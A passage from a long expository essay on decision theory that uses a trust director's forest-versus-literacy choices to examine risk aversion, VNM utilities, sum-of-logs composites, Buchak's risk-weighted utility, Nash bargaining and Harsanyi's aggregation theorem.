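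Economists have had a more careful version of the same dispute. Harsanyi claimed that his theorems support utilitarianism because they make overall good a sum of people's VNM utilities. Amartya Sen replied that VNM utilities matter for predicting choices under uncertainty, but that discussions of welfare don't always have to use them. Harsanyi called discussing welfare without them a "cumbersome camouflage operation". Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, suggests that Harsanyi may have thought a concept has content only if some procedure measures it, whereas Sen was willing to rely on introspection. She rejects both positions. In her view, before decision theory existed, it was indeterminate which of several numerical scales words like "well-being" referred to, so the dispute is about meaning rather than substance.

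Fleurbaey and Mongin (2016) respond to Sen's complaint by adding an assumption from outside the theorem. They assume an observer who already ranks sure alternatives by the sum of utilities in the sense of Bentham and Edgeworth, who were not concerned with risk. With this assumption, asking whether the theorem supports utilitarianism is no longer circular.

As the objection says, an agent is risk-neutral in her own VNM utility by definition. But the definition also determines which claims about the director have content. "She is averse to risk in forest area" and "her component utility is ln x" both do, because her answers could show them to be false. The first would be false if she valued the forest flip at 5, and the second if she valued it at 2.25. No answer could make it true that she maximises expected utility and is averse to risk in that same utility, so the logarithms can't be evidence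 for that claim.

Baccelli and Mongin (2016) describe representation theorems as equivalences between statements about preferences and statements about utility. This suggests checking any claim about risk aversion by translating it back into preferences. If the director's component utility is ln x, she finds a sure 3 and the forest flip equally good. If she is also averse to risk in ln x, she prefers the sure 3, which contradicts her finding them equally good.

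The theorems derive the director's utilities from her behaviour, so any worry she has about variation is already reflected in the numbers. Luce, in *Inherent individual differences in utility*, insists that the representation belongs to the scientist and not to the decision maker. The wrong reading is appealing partly because we imagine the director consulting a utility in her head and then worrying about how much it might vary.

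The circularity doesn't make the mistake harmless either. An analyst who takes the second logarithm with k = 1 will advise the director to accept a sure 2.5 square kilometres instead of the forest flip. The director values the flip at 3 square kilometres, so following the advice would leave her half a square kilometre worse off.

The definition leaves open whether there is some other scale of how good outcomes are, measured without gambles, about which she could be risk averse. That would be a substantive claim, but anyone who makes it has to say what the scale is and how to measure it.

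### Checking what is inside a logarithm

Before reading risk aversion off a logarithm, we need to know where the numbers inside it came from.

1. Does the term count something, such as square kilometres, adults or dollars? Then it is a quantity, and the logarithm in a sum of logs is a claim about risk in that quantity. Offer the director a coin flip over it, with everything else fixed, and see whether she values the flip at the geometric mean.
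2. Did someone work out the term from the director's answers about tickets or certainty equivalents? Then it is a component utility and already includes her attitude to risk. Take it out of the logarithm and use the two-component form instead.
3. Did the term come from ratings, or from trade-offs between sure outcomes? Then it may be a riskless value, like the thermometer ratings in the Canadian health surveys. A curve applied to it can express a real attitude to risk, but only answers about gambles can show which curve is right. Bouyssou and Vansnick, in *‘Utilite cardinale’ dans le certain et choix dans le risque*, give the conditions under which such a scale and a VNM utility agree except for their zero and unit. If they agree, the right curve is a straight line.
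4. Is the origin of the numbers unclear? Add 1 to every value of the term and see whether the recommended choices change. If they do, someone has to explain what the zero means. "No forest" is a good explanation, and "the lowest score on our scale" usually isn't.

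## What aversion to risk in value can still mean

The director can be averse to risk in how good the results are, as long as we measure "how good" without using gambles. We can build such a measure from her choices between sure outcomes.

### Building a scale from sure choices

Suppose her sure choices follow the product xy. She then finds 3 square kilometres of forest with 100 literate adults as good as 1 square kilometre with 300, so raising forest from 1 to 3 is worth as much to her as raising literacy from 100 adults to 300. She also finds 9 square kilometres with 100 adults as good as 3 with 300, so raising forest from 3 to 9 is worth that same rise in literacy. The two steps in forest are therefore equal in value. If 1 square kilometre has a value of 0 and 3 has a value of 1, then 9 has a value of 2.

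Repeating this makes value the logarithm of area. If her sure choices followed x + y instead, she would answer 3 and then 5, and value would rise linearly with area. Either way, the result is her riskless value. The value of an outcome is the value of its forest plus the value of its literacy. We can choose only the zero point of each scale and the unit they share.

For the xy director, 3 square kilometres lies halfway in value between 1 and 9. She is neutral about risk in value if she finds a sure 3 exactly as good as the forest flip, and averse to it if she would accept a smaller sure area instead of the flip.

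*A Conceptual Foundation for the Theory of Risk Aversion*, by Yonatan Aumann (2016), describes two earlier proposals of this kind. (A different Aumann did without the completeness axiom.) In 1982, James Dyer and Rakesh Sarin assumed that people can compare improvements, for instance by judging that going from 1 to 3 square kilometres is a bigger gain than going from 7 to 9. Under some technical conditions, these judgements determine a value scale, and Dyer and Sarin measured risk aversion by the curvature of VNM utility as a function of value on that scale. They called this measure relative risk aversion, although economists already used that name for x times the Arrow-Pratt coefficient. In 1988, David Bell and Howard Raiffa proposed a similar measure with a clearer name, intrinsic risk aversion, and showed how to obtain the value scale from trade-offs between several components.

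### The yardstick argument

These proposals leave open what shape the bend can take. Alaoui and Penta (2025) argue in *What's in a u?* that very few shapes are possible. They imagine two observers who watch someone turn down gambles over money. One thinks extra money matters less and less to this person, and the other thinks the person dislikes risk. To determine which observer is right, Alaoui and Penta add a second good, the yardstick, in which the person can express what each sum is worth.

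For the director, let f(x) be the amount of the yardstick that she finds as good as x square kilometres of forest, and let t be the amount of it she already has. The yardstick has to meet two conditions:

- She ranks sure outcomes by f(x) + t.
- Her preferences among forest lotteries do not depend on t. Alaoui and Penta call this yardstick neutrality.

By the first condition, her VNM utility must be g(f(x) + t) for some increasing function g. By the second, a change in t leaves her forest lotteries in the same order, so it can alter only the zero and the unit of her utility for forest. The Arrow-Pratt coefficient ignores zeros and units. Applied to g, it must therefore be the same at f(x) + t as at f(x), whatever t is. In other words, it is a constant, which we can call a:

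−g″(V)/g′(V) = a.

Apart from the choice of zero and unit, the only functions with this property are

g(V) = V if a = 0, and g(V) = (1 − e^(−aV))/a otherwise.

So the bending function is either linear or exponential. A positive *a* means aversion to what Alaoui and Penta call pure risk, and a negative *a* means a liking for it.

The simplest case is a company that maximises profit. It measures value in money, so a second million is worth as much to it as the first. Such a company must be risk neutral only if a is 0. Economists usually conclude that it must be risk neutral regardless, and then struggle to explain why companies buy insurance.

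The director can use literacy, measured in units of value, as the yardstick for forest, so no imaginary good is needed. Yardstick neutrality then becomes the familiar condition that forest is utility independent of literacy. Aumann proves the corresponding result for several components, which is that VNM utility is an exponential or linear function of riskless value exactly when each component is utility independent of the others. The exponential case gives the multiplicative form, because the exponential of a sum is a product.

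Yardstick neutrality is the assumption to question. A director with the composite ln(x + y) violates it because she becomes more tolerant of forest risk as literacy rises, which doesn't seem unreasonable. Alaoui and Penta would answer that literacy is then a poor yardstick for her. In their view, if the amount of some other good affected which money gambles a person accepted, an ordinary utility function for money would omit a variable and its meaning would be unclear. That is a good reason to look for a better yardstick, but one may not exist.

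They suggest making a yardstick if necessary. Suppose some fraction of a large group of anonymous strangers each receive a token. If the director prefers more strangers to receive tokens, that fraction might serve as the yardstick. We could check whether it affects her choices about forest, first between sure outcomes and then between lotteries. They also prove that two goods that pass both checks can't give conflicting scales, provided at least one good is interchangeable with the ideal yardstick.

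### When value is the logarithm

Suppose the riskless value of forest is ln x. Substituting this for V gives the director's utility for forest:

u(x) = (1 − x^(−a))/a, or ln x if a = 0.

Alaoui and Penta show in general that the Arrow-Pratt coefficient of u is a·f′(x) plus the Arrow-Pratt coefficient of f. Here f′(x) and the coefficient of f are both 1/x, so the total is (1 + a)/x. Multiplying by x gives the relative coefficient, 1 + a. The 1 comes from the falling value of extra forest, and the a comes from the attitude to risk in value.

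For the flip between 1 and 9 square kilometres, the certainty equivalent C satisfies

C^(−a) = ½(1 + 9^(−a)).

When a is 1, the right side is 5/9, so C is 9/5, or 1.8. The next table leaves out constants that affect only the zero point and the unit of utility.

| a | Utility for forest | Relative coefficient | Worth of the forest flip, in km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | x | 0 | 5 |
| −½ | √x | ½ | 4 |
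| 0 | ln x | 1 | 3 |
| ½ | −1/√x | 1½ | 2.25 |
| 1 | −1/x | 2 | 1.8 |
| 2 | −1/x² | 3 | 1.41 |

If value is ln x, a director who values the flip at its mean of 5 is neutral about risk in area but likes risk in value. A director who values it at 3 is neutral about risk in value. One who values it at 2.25 is more averse to risk than the logarithm implies, so it is coherent to say that her value is ln x and that she dislikes risk in it. But her VNM utility is then −1/√x, not ln x.

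Alaoui and Penta report that estimates of the relative coefficient for money usually lie between 1 and 4. If the riskless value of money were its logarithm, a would be between 0 and 3. Bernoulli, who averaged ln x directly, in effect assumed that a was 0.

With the exponential, unlike a second logarithm, the director's choices do not depend on where we put the zero of value. If we use ln x + k instead of ln x, every x^(−a) is multiplied by the same factor, e^(−ak), which doesn't affect the choices. But the unit of value does matter. If we halve it, every value doubles, and a has to be half as large to describe the same choices. We can therefore compare a between two people only if the unit of value means the same for both.

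The same a must also fit how the director values gambles over literacy. Suppose she spends a third of her budget on forest and two thirds on literacy whatever the prices, so her riskless value is ln x + 2 ln y. The relative coefficient is still 1 + a for forest, but it is 1 + 2a for literacy, because the same percentage change in literacy changes value twice as much. If she values the forest flip at 1.8 square kilometres, then a is 1, and she should value a coin flip between 100 and 900 adults at about 141. If she values it at 300 instead, no single a fits both answers, so either the value scale or yardstick neutrality is wrong for her.

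Alaoui and Penta use the same reasoning to explain why someone's attitude to financial risk may not predict their attitude to other risks. In their example, a wealthy racing driver insures his property and spreads his investments, but takes great risks on the track. He can be averse to pure risk in both settings and still drive this way if the value he places on each further success as a driver rises steeply enough.

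### Risk in value and correlation

The attitude to risk in value also determines whether the director prefers the mixed flip or the matched flip. Let V = v(x) + w(y) be her riskless value and g(V) her composite. The possible values are

- v(9) + w(9) or v(1) + w(1) in the matched flip
- v(9) + w(1) or v(1) + w(9) in the mixed flip.

The values in the two flips add up to the same total, so the flips have the same average value. But both values in the mixed flip lie between those in the matched flip, so the mixed flip has less risk in value. A director who is averse to that risk prefers the mixed flip, one who likes it prefers the matched flip, and one who is neutral is indifferent. The cross-derivative of the composite, g″(V)·v′(x)·w′(y), gives the same answer, because v and w are increasing and it therefore has the same sign as g″(V).

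Aumann also proves the converse. If the director prefers the mixed flip for every pair of ranges, her composite is strictly concave in riskless value. Correlation aversion and aversion to risk in value are therefore the same attitude for anyone with both a VNM utility and an additive value scale.

| Composite | Riskless value V | Composite in terms of V | Attitude to risk in value |
|---|---|---|---|
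| x + y | x + y | V | neutral |
| ln(x + y) | x + y | ln V | averse |
| xy | ln x + ln y | e^V | likes it |
| √(xy) | ln x + ln y | e^(V/2) | likes it |
| ln x + ln y | ln x + ln y | V | neutral |
| −1/(xy) | ln x + ln y | −e^(−V) | averse |

The director with utility ln(x + y) is averse to risk in total value because the logarithm applies to that total. In ln x + ln y, the logarithms only convert areas and numbers of adults into value. To make the second director averse to risk in value, we have to apply a concave function to the sum, such as −e^(−a(ln x + ln y)). With a = 1, this equals −1/(xy), which makes the mixed flip as good as a sure (3, 3) and the matched flip as good as a sure (1.41, 1.41), approximately.

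Aumann argues that additive VNM utilities leave no room for an attitude to risk. If two directors have additive utilities and agree about every sure outcome, they must also agree about every gamble, however curved their component utilities are.

We can apply the same test to composites built from answers to questions about tickets. The director whose answers gave 0.5u₁ + 0.3u₂ + 0.2u₁u₂ likes risk in value, because her interaction term is positive. The Health Utilities Index also implies a liking for risk in value, because its score rises exponentially with the sum of the logarithms of its multipliers. An analyst who saw only that people turned down gambles on a single component might be surprised by this.

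Aumann shows that if the director adds clinics as a third cause, and riskless value is additive over forest, literacy and clinics, she can't prefer the mixed flip for forest and literacy but the matched flip for literacy and clinics. This is because the same g applies to the total in both cases. If she does have those preferences, she has no single attitude to risk in value for her composite to represent.

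### Whether riskless value is real

As Alaoui and Penta recount, Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage held in 1952 that a VNM utility represents only an attitude to risk. Friedman preferred to call it a "choice-generating function", so that nobody would mistake it for a measure of satisfaction.

If we know only how the director chooses among forest gambles, this caution is justified. Suppose her choices fit ln x for areas between 1 and 9 square kilometres. Her riskless value could be ln x, with a = 0. But it could also be −ln(4 − ln x), with a = 1, because

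1 − e^(ln(4 − ln x)) = ln x − 3,

which is the same VNM utility with a different zero. On the second scale, 3 square kilometres is only 40% of the way from 1 to 9 in value. She accepts it in place of a flip whose average is 50% of the way up, so she is averse to risk in value. No forest gamble in this range could tell us which description is right.

Stefánsson and Bradley (2019), in *What Is Risk Aversion?*, nevertheless think the descriptions differ. They retell a story by the philosopher Bengt Hansson, in which a professional gambler refuses to exchange his only copy of a favourite book for a coin flip between no copies and three. A decision analyst tells him he is risk averse. The gambler replies that he has trained himself to be neutral about risk, but has almost no use for a second or third copy. Stefánsson and Bradley argue that a theory that only records choices can't explain his refusal.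 It also can't easily justify advice, since an adviser needs to know what people value before they choose.

Trade-offs between forest and literacy can help here, because they are choices too. But a follower of Friedman and Savage can accept all the answers about these trade-offs and still object to calling the additive scale "value", because the product xy ranks the sure outcomes in the same order as ln x + ln y. If we measured value by xy, the director with composite xy would be neutral to risk in value, and the sum-of-logs director would be averse to it after all.

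To choose between the scales, we could ask whether raising forest from 1 to 3 square kilometres is a bigger improvement when 900 adults can read than when 100 can. On the additive scale, the improvement is the same size in both cases. On the product scale, it is nine times as big when 900 can read. Dyer and Sarin assumed people could make this kind of comparison, but Friedman and Savage would distrust it because no choice between sure outcomes depends on the answer.

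Aumann gives a reason to prefer the additive scale that doesn't depend on such judgements. Suppose that the director protects a new forest each year, that her riskless value is the sum of the logarithms of the areas, and that a is 1. Each year she takes a sure 1.8 square kilometres over the flip between 1 and 9. After 20 years, there is a 98% chance that the flips would have given her a series of forests she considers better. With probability 1, the sure series eventually falls behind for good. If a were 0, she would demand a sure 3 square kilometres each year instead of the flip, and neither series would stay ahead for ever.

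This lets Aumann define risk aversion without numbers, as a policy of taking certainty equivalents that almost surely ends in an outcome the agent likes less. He proves that utilities concave in the additive scale correspond to a weak version of this definition. The definition gives the additive scale a role in the director's preferences that the product scale lacks. It does not make her policy a mistake, since she may care enough about the 2% of cases in which the flips do worse.

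In *Welfare vs. Utility*, Franz Dietrich (2026) defends a measure of welfare that differs from VNM utility. He combines working hypotheses about welfare with purely ordinal evidence, such as people's choices or their reports about which of two situations is better for them. He argues that a VNM utility reflects both a person's welfare and their attitude to "intrinsic risk", meaning risk in welfare itself. His assumptions differ from those of Alaoui and Penta, who point out that he too finds an attitude described by a single constant, like a.

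If he is right, economists who read welfare directly from VNM utilities have mixed people's attitudes to risk into their measure of welfare, which affects how they apply Harsanyi's theorem to society. However, his own measure is justified only if its hypotheses hold. Choices among forest gambles are consistent with both ln x and −ln(4 − ln x), so a sceptic can accept the choices and the proof but reject a hypothesis and refuse to call either function a measure of welfare.

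### Buchak's risk-weighted utility

So far the director has maximised expected utility. In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, Lara Buchak argues that a rational agent need not do this. In one of her examples, Alice needs $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more, whereas Bob enjoys the second $50 as much as the first but wants to be sure of getting something. Both prefer a sure $50 to a coin flip between $0 and $100. Expected utility theory can represent these preferences only with a curved utility function for money, even though only Alice values the second $50 less than the first.

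Buchak gives Bob a straight utility and adds a risk function r. A gamble that yields the better of two outcomes with probability p has the value

u(worse) + r(p)·[u(better) − u(worse)].

The agent starts with the worse outcome, which is guaranteed, and adds the possible improvement, weighted by r(p) instead of its probability p. If r(p) = p, this is expected utility. In Buchak's example, a cautious agent has r(p) = p², so an improvement with a probability of 1/2 gets a weight of only 1/4.

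A director with this risk function and utility x values the forest flip at

1 + ¼ × (9 − 1) = 3 square kilometres.

Bernoulli's logarithm gives the same value. To tell the two apart, we can add 4 square kilometres to both outcomes. Buchak's agent values the new flip, between 5 and 13, at 7 square kilometres, so her risk premium is still 2. The logarithm gives 8.06, so the premium falls to 0.94.

For gambles with more outcomes, the agent starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds the gain in utility from each outcome to the next better one, multiplied by r(p), where p is the chance of doing at least that well. The same r(p) = p² accounts for the choices in Allais's problem, even if utility is linear in money. In the first choice, the 20% chance of £1,000 is worth 0.2² × 1,000 = £40 and the 19% chance of £1,200 is worth 0.19² × 1,200 = £43, so the agent takes the chance of £1,200.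 In the other choice, the gamble is worth 0.99² × 1,000 + 0.19² × 200 = £987, so she takes the certain £1,000.

Buchak's theory also avoids a problem with small gambles. She cites Matthew Rabin's proof about people who maximise expected utility. If such a person would turn down a coin flip between losing $100 and gaining $110 at every level of wealth, they must also turn down a flip between losing $1,000 and gaining any sum, however large. In Buchak's theory, an agent with r(p) = p² and linear utility turns down the small flip but accepts the large one once the gain exceeds $3,000.

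In this theory, an agent can be averse to risk in her utility. Suppose u is ln x + ln y and r(p) is p². The director then prefers the mixed flip, because she gives the better outcome of the matched flip a weight of only ¼. Her aversion comes from r rather than the logarithms, since she would be indifferent if r(p) were p and u stayed the same. An analyst would also need a different way to measure u than the usual question about tickets, because an outcome a quarter of the way up her utility scale is as good to her as a ticket with a 50% chance of the best outcome.

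Stefánsson and Bradley find it hard to accept Buchak's view that the risk function represents how an agent "structures the realization of his aims", rather than a belief or a desire. Someone who prefers a sure $5 to an even chance of $10 would rather the world were such that they got the $5, and will hedge bets to make it so. Buchak herself regards trying to make the world fit an attitude as the mark of a desire.

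Her reply is that two people can want the same outcomes equally strongly and agree about the chances, yet pursue those outcomes differently. One might secure a moderate outcome while the other keeps open the chance of an excellent one, and neither has to want risk, or its absence, for its own sake. This is convincing for Bob, who only wants money. It is less convincing for a director who would pay to be rid of uncertainty because she dislikes it, since wanting to be rid of it is clearly a desire.

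### Desires about chances

Stefánsson and Bradley treat every attitude to risk as a desire about chances. In Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, an agent assigns a degree of desirability to propositions about the world. Stefánsson and Bradley extend this theory to propositions such as "there is a 50% chance that the forest will survive". The agent can then value chances themselves, as well as the outcomes they might lead to.

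Suppose the desirability of forest runs from 0 at 1 square kilometre to 1 at 9. Let D(p) be the desirability of a gamble that gives 9 square kilometres with probability p and 1 otherwise. Expected utility theory requires D(p) to equal p. Stefánsson and Bradley call this condition linearity and do not think rationality requires it. If the director values the forest flip at 3 square kilometres, we learn only that D(½) equals the desirability of 3. If desirability rises in a straight line with area, both are ¼, and she dislikes the risk itself. If it rises with the logarithm of area, both are ½, and she is cautious only because each extra square kilometre matters less to her than the one before.

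A second kind of question can distinguish between these explanations. Suppose one site has a known 50% chance of escaping drought. At another site, drought is either certain or impossible, and the director thinks the two equally likely. The forest will cover 9 square kilometres without a drought and 1 with one. In Jeffrey's theory, the second site is worth the average of D(0) and D(1), which is ½. If she prefers the site with the known chance, D(½) must be greater than ½.

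Many people prefer known chances in experiments like this. If the director shares this preference and values the forest flip at 3 square kilometres, the desirability of 3 must also be greater than ½. Her desirability for forest then flattens even faster than the logarithm, and she values an even chance at more than half of a certainty. This is the opposite of Buchak's explanation, in which a cautious agent gives an even chance a weight of less than half. Buchak's theory can't account for a preference between the two sites, because r depends only on the probability the director assigns to success, which is ½ for both. Some of its defenders may count this as an advantage, since they consider such preferences irrational.

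Stefánsson and Bradley also cite a study by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, in which the median person valued a 5% chance of $100 at $14, an even chance at $36 and a 95% chance at $78. For someone with a straight or concave utility for money, r(0.05) must be at least 0.14, so r(p) = p² can't describe these answers, although a risk function of another shape could. In Stefánsson and Bradley's view, the figures show only the rate at which people exchange money for chances, not how much of the pattern comes from the value of money and how much from the value of chances.

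The obvious objection is that chances matter only because of what they lead to. If the forest has survived, it seems odd to care whether its chance of surviving had been 50% or 90%. Stefánsson and Bradley use the name "chance neutrality" for the principle that one shouldn't care about past chances once the outcome is known. They show that it leads to linearity if the agent's degrees of belief match the chances she knows. They reply that chance neutrality is a claim about what is worth wanting, not a condition for wanting things consistently. The example of the mother who tosses a coin for the treat supports their reply, because once Abbie has the treat, the mother may still be glad that Ben had a fair chance of it, without her preferences conflicting.

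Their reply shows that such desires can be consistent, but the account is hard to test. If the director may attach any desirability to any chance, almost any set of choices about forest gambles will fit some combination of D and desirability for forest. To test the account, an analyst has to ask about known and unknown chances together, as with the two drought sites.

The account also allows the director to feel differently about chances of different things. Stefánsson and Bradley mention a professional gambler who is neutral in the casino but extremely cautious about his health. Alaoui and Penta would have to explain both attitudes with one constant and two value scales. If the director's forest flip implies that she should value the literacy flip at 141 adults, and she insists on 300, she may still be consistent, perhaps because she minds risks to the forest more than risks to the classes.

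## Taking the logarithm before or after averaging over the chances

"Maximise the sum of logs" can mean two things when the results are uncertain. The director can take the logarithms for each possible outcome and then average over the chances, which is what maximising expected utility requires. Or she can average each component over the chances and then take the logarithms of the averages. If E is the average over the chances, the two procedures maximise

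- combining first: E[ln x + ln y]
- averaging first: ln E[x] + ln E[y].

Suppose one project is sure to give P = (9, 1), another is sure to give Q = (1, 9), and a third gives either P or Q, depending on a coin flip.

| Option | Average amounts | Combining first | Averaging first |
|---|---|---|---|
| P for sure | (9, 1) | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| Q for sure | (1, 9) | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| Coin flip between P and Q | (5, 5) | 2.20 | 3.22 |

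The procedures agree about P and Q, as they do about every sure outcome. But averaging first makes the coin flip as good as a sure (5, 5), which the trust has no chance of getting. A director who averages first therefore prefers the coin flip to either of its possible outcomes.

The order also determines what the logarithms imply about risk. With literacy fixed at 400 adults, a director who combines first values the forest flip at 3 square kilometres. One who averages first values it at 5, so she is neutral about risk in forest despite the logarithms. She could leave the logarithms out, because E[x] times E[y] ranks every lottery as ln E[x] + ln E[y] does. For a director who combines first, the product and the sum of logs represent different attitudes to risk.

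Taking the logarithm after averaging gives ln u₁ + ln u₂ a coherent reading when u₁ and u₂ are meant to be component utilities. With literacy fixed, ln E[u₁] ranks forest lotteries by E[u₁], as a component utility should. However, the director no longer maximises the expected value of any composite.

### Why no VNM utility fits

As with the mother's coin toss, the flip's expected utility can't exceed the utilities of both prizes, so no VNM utility, with or without logarithms, can rank the flip above both P and Q.

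In *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, Peitler and Schlag (2024) use a short argument to identify the axiom at fault. We can think of getting P for certain as a coin flip that gives P on either side.

- The director prefers "P on heads, Q on tails" to "P on heads, P on tails". The two differ only on tails, so by independence she must prefer Q to P.
- She also prefers "P on heads, Q on tails" to "Q on heads, Q on tails". These differ only on heads, so she must prefer P to Q.

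She can't do both. Her preferences are still complete, transitive and, for positive amounts, continuous, so independence is the only one of the four conditions she violates.

### Flipping the coin again

Suppose the director chooses the flip and the coin gives her (9, 1). That is worth 2.20, and another flip between (9, 1) and (1, 9) would be worth 3.22, so she wants to flip again. She would give up to 40% of both amounts for the chance, because that would reduce the average outcome from (5, 5) to (3, 3), which is worth 2.20.

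If each new flip reduces both amounts by 10%, she accepts every time. After ten flips, the trust has either 3.1 square kilometres and 35 literate adults or 0.35 square kilometres and 310 literate adults. Either outcome is about a third of the corresponding original prize.

Looking ahead reduces her losses. If she knows she will get exactly ten offers, she can foresee that she will accept the last one whatever happens before it, so each earlier flip would lose her 10% for nothing. So she refuses the first nine and accepts the tenth. But she still gives up a tenth of everything to exchange one result of a fair coin for another.

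She could avoid paying by sticking to her original plan, because both causes have already had their chance. She would then refuse to flip again if a coin flip had produced (9, 1), but would want to flip if someone had given her (9, 1). That policy may be sensible, but the formula does not describe it, because the formula depends only on the amounts and the chances still ahead.

### The fairness defence

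The best-known reason to prefer a lottery to its prizes is fairness. Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, used fairness to argue against the economist John Harsanyi's utilitarian theory. In the example, as Li and colleagues present it, only one of two people can receive a benefit, and a planner can either give it to one of them outright or toss a coin. The two possible results are equally good, so expected utility makes the planner indifferent, but Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives both people a chance.

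Averaging first ranks the coin toss higher, as he does. If having the good counts as 1 and lacking it as 0, giving it outright to one person produces averages of 1 and 0, whose product is 0. Tossing a coin gives each person an average of ½, and the product is ¼. The mother who would rather toss a coin for the treat has the same preference.

The usual reply is that heads and tails exclude each other. If the coin lands heads, nothing that would have happened on tails takes place, so it is hard to see how the tails result could make the heads result any better. Paul Samuelson criticised the independence condition in 1950, but by 1952 this argument had persuaded him to accept it. Li and colleagues also find the argument persuasive. They think judging each possible result separately is more plausible than judging each person separately, though they admit that this ranking is informal and that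 other considerations can override it.

Diamond's defenders can answer that the person who lost the coin toss really did have a fair chance. But then that chance is part of what happened, so the planner can include it in the description of the outcome, as the mother could, and still combine before averaging over the chances.

Averaging first also captures only part of fairness. In an example from the philosopher John Broome, one lottery has even odds of giving the good to both people or to neither, and another has even odds of giving it to one person or the other. Each person has a 50% chance in both lotteries, so averaging first can't distinguish them. But the two people always end up equal in the first lottery and never in the second. Someone who cares about equal results has a reason to prefer the first, and can express that preference only by combining the two people's results before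 averaging.

The fairness defence is even weaker for a director with two causes. If x and y were the benefits to two villages, fairness between them might matter, because people in either village could complain that they never had a chance. A forest can't make that complaint when the trust spends its money on reading lessons, so it's hard to see who or what would be owed a fair chance when the choice is between forest and literacy.

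Changing when the coin is tossed can help show whether the director has a reason for liking the flip. Suppose someone has already tossed the coin and sealed the result in an envelope. Li and colleagues suggest that people then think more about the results, but more about the chances if the toss is still to come. The director knows the same amount in both cases. If she likes the flip only when the toss is still to come, the way we described the choice probably explains her preference.

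### When many results add up

A better reason for averaging first is that the trust may run many projects and care only about their totals. Suppose it runs 100 projects, each of which gives (9, 1) or (1, 9) on its own coin toss. The average totals are 500 square kilometres and 50,000 adults, or (500, 500). A director who combines first, applying the sum of logs to the totals, values the programme at about (498, 498). Averaging first gives almost the same answer with less work.

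The approximation depends on the coins being independent. If a single drought decides all 100 projects, the totals are (900, 100) or (100, 900). She values either one only as much as (300, 300), but averaging before taking the logarithm still gives (500, 500).

In multi-objective reinforcement learning, software learns by trial and error to pursue several rewards. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, call averaging each reward before combining them "scalarised expected returns", and combining the rewards before averaging "expected scalarised returns". They consider averaging first natural when the same policy runs many times, and combining first natural for a patient who will undergo a treatment only once.

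### Nash's bargaining product

Bargaining theory contains the best-known rule that averages first. John Nash proposed in 1950 that two parties should choose the agreement that maximises

(E[u₁] − d₁) × (E[u₂] − d₂),

where u₁ and u₂ are their VNM utilities and d₁ and d₂ are the utilities they would get without an agreement. The pair (d₁, d₂) is the disagreement point. Maximising the product is the same as maximising the sum of the logarithms of the two gains. Each party judges a proposed lottery by its own expected utility, so the averaging comes before the logarithm.

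People who write about fair division often use "the sum of logs" to mean averaging over the chances first and then taking the logarithm. *Proportional Fairness for Harmful Decisions* (2026), for example, considers lotteries over public projects and treats maximising the sum of the logs of people's expected utilities as equivalent to maximising the product of those expected utilities.

Suppose two heirs want the same painting, and neither will get it unless they agree. Each has a utility of 1 for owning it and 0 otherwise. Giving it to either heir makes the product of their expected utilities 0, while tossing a fair coin for it makes the product ¼, the highest possible. The lottery again ranks above both of its prizes. Peitler and Schlag use a case of this form to prove that no arbitrator whose preferences satisfy the VNM axioms could always choose as Nash's rule does. The same is true of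 the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

The disagreement point solves a problem that made ln u₁ + ln u₂ unusable as a composite. The zero of a VNM utility is arbitrary, and moving it changes the logarithm's recommendations. But suppose we replace u₁ with au₁ + b, where a is positive. Then E[u₁] becomes aE[u₁] + b and d₁ becomes ad₁ + b, so the gain becomes

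(aE[u₁] + b) − (ad₁ + b) = a(E[u₁] − d₁).

The arbitrary b has cancelled, and the a only adds ln a to the logarithm for every agreement.

The result depends on the disagreement point, though. If the first heir could get a utility of 0.4 without an agreement and the second still nothing, the rule maximises (p − 0.4)(1 − p), where p is the first heir's chance of the painting. The best p is 0.7, so a better alternative to agreement gives the first heir a better chance. When a problem has no obvious disagreement point, someone has to choose one. *Multi-Dimensional Matching* (2026) uses each person's expected utility if a random draw decided who got what.

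The heirs can also sign a contract beforehand that rules out a second flip, since whoever loses will want one. The contract makes sense because two people with opposed interests have to live with the result. The director has only her own preferences to satisfy, and if she wants another flip, no one else can hold her to the first.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi started from the opposite position. He required overall judgements about a society to satisfy the VNM axioms, and in 1955 he derived a weighted sum. Greaves states the theorem with three assumptions:

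- The overall ranking of lotteries satisfies the axioms of expected utility.
- So does the ranking of lotteries for each person.
- If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall. (This is a Pareto condition, applied before anyone knows how the lottery will turn out.)

The overall VNM utility must then have the form

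U = k₀ + k₁u₁ + … + kₙuₙ,

in which we can choose positive weights k₁ to kₙ.

In the director's case, we replace people with components. The crucial assumption then implies that two lotteries are equally good overall if they are equally good for forest and equally good for literacy. So the director must be indifferent between the matched flip and the mixed flip. This rules out an interaction term, as additive independence did.

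Peitler and Schlag prove the theorem for any finite set of outcomes. They choose a few basic outcomes whose component utilities are varied enough for some set of weights to reproduce the overall utility of each one. For every other outcome, they construct two lotteries that are equally good on every component. One lottery includes the new outcome, and all the other prizes in both are basic outcomes. The Pareto condition makes the two lotteries equally good overall, which determines the new outcome's overall utility. The weights that fit the basic outcomes also fit the new one. Unlike the scaling proof in the essay on zero utilities, this proof works even if no outcome changes only one component. They also mention that Harsanyi's own proof contained a mistake, which led others to publish new proofs.

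A sum-of-logs director who combines the components before averaging over the chances satisfies all the assumptions, with ln x and ln y as her component utilities. A director who uses the composite xy violates the Pareto condition, because she prefers the two amounts to be high together or low together. A sum-of-logs director who averages each component first satisfies the Pareto condition but violates the axioms for the overall ranking. So Harsanyi's theorem will persuade either of the last two directors only if she already accepts the assumption she violates.

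Greaves lists several objections to the Pareto condition, of which the most relevant concerns equality. Suppose a coin flip between utilities of (9, 1) and (1, 9) gives two people 5 each on average, and the alternative is a sure 4.9 each. The condition requires us to choose the flip. But someone who values equality may think (4.9, 4.9) is better than either (9, 1) or (1, 9), so she knows in advance that she will think the flip was a mistake however it lands. Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve made an argument of this kind in 2013, saying that we should decide as we would with full information. A director who values balance between her causes could object in the same way.

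Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont object that people's factual beliefs don't deserve the same deference as their tastes. Their objection matters when people disagree about the probabilities, but the director has only one set of beliefs.

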